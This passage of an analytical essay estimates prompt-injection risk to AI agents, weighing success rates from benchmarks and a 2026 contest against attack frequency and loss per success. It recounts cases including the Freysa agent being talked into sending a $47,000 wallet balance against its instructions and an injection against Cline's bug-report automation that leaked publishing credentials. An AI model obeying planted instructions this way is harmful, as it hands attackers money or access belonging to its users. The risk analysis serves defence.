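Estimating risk means multiplying an attack's success rate by the number of attempts and the loss per success. Testers choose how many attempts to make, so a test can't show how many an agent will face in real use. Similarly, Bazinska and colleagues note that their benchmark measures what a model does after reading a poisoned document, but not how likely the agent is to retrieve that document.

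Contest conditions also help the attacker. Participants in the 2026 contest saw the conversation so far, knew exactly which action to aim for and got quick feedback. A criminal who emails a stranger's agent usually has none of these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Real attackers can recover some of the advantage by practising on their own copy of a publicly available model. The contest also left out attacks over several turns, which could succeed more often.

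Dziemian and colleagues warn that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. Whether it does depends on how many of those inputs are attacks. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter only about three planted instructions a year. But a determined attacker who knew an agent's email address could send it ten a day.

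For most agents, the number of attempts and the loss per success are much less certain than the success rate. Suppose an agent follows 2% of planted instructions. With one attempt a year and a loss of $5,000 per success, its expected annual loss is $100. With 100 attempts a year and a loss of $500,000 per success, it is $1 million. Better testing might change the 2% to 1% or 4%, which would matter far less than the 10,000-fold difference between those two estimates.

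### Documented losses

There is little published evidence of what successful injections cost. Cross gives an average of $5.89 million for a breach caused by prompt injection and attributes the figure to IBM. IBM sells security services, and its surveys of breach costs cover companies that know they had a breach, so the average leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and probably most that did little damage. A few very large breaches can also raise it a lot. Multiplying $5.89 million by the number of injected instructions an agent is likely to follow would therefore greatly overstate the loss for most agents.

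Demonstrations of attacks are much easier to find than data on actual losses. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their demonstrations showed what an attacker could do but didn't measure victims' losses.

One attack that did lead to a payment took place in a game. In November 2024 an agent called Freysa controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, with instructions never to send the money to anyone. Players paid for each message they sent it, and the 482nd persuaded it to transfer the whole balance, about $47,000. This was a direct attack, and it wasn't a theft because the organisers had offered the money as a prize. After the 481 failures, the rule of three would have put the success rate below about 0.6% per attempt, but even a rate that low can give an agent little protection when attempts continue.

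In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. People downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. Shortly before, a researcher had disclosed that outsiders could obtain the credentials for publishing new versions by using prompt injection against Cline's automated handling of bug reports. The attacker probably used this method. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the direct damage was probably small, but the attacker could have used the same access to install password-stealing software on all of those machines.

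In the Cline case, the number of machines at risk depended on what the stolen credentials allowed, not on how easily the model was fooled. Until more companies publish their losses, a team can most reliably estimate the loss from a successful attack by looking at its own agent's permissions. If payment software caps refunds at $50, a fraudulent refund can't cost more than that, though an attacker may be able to repeat it.
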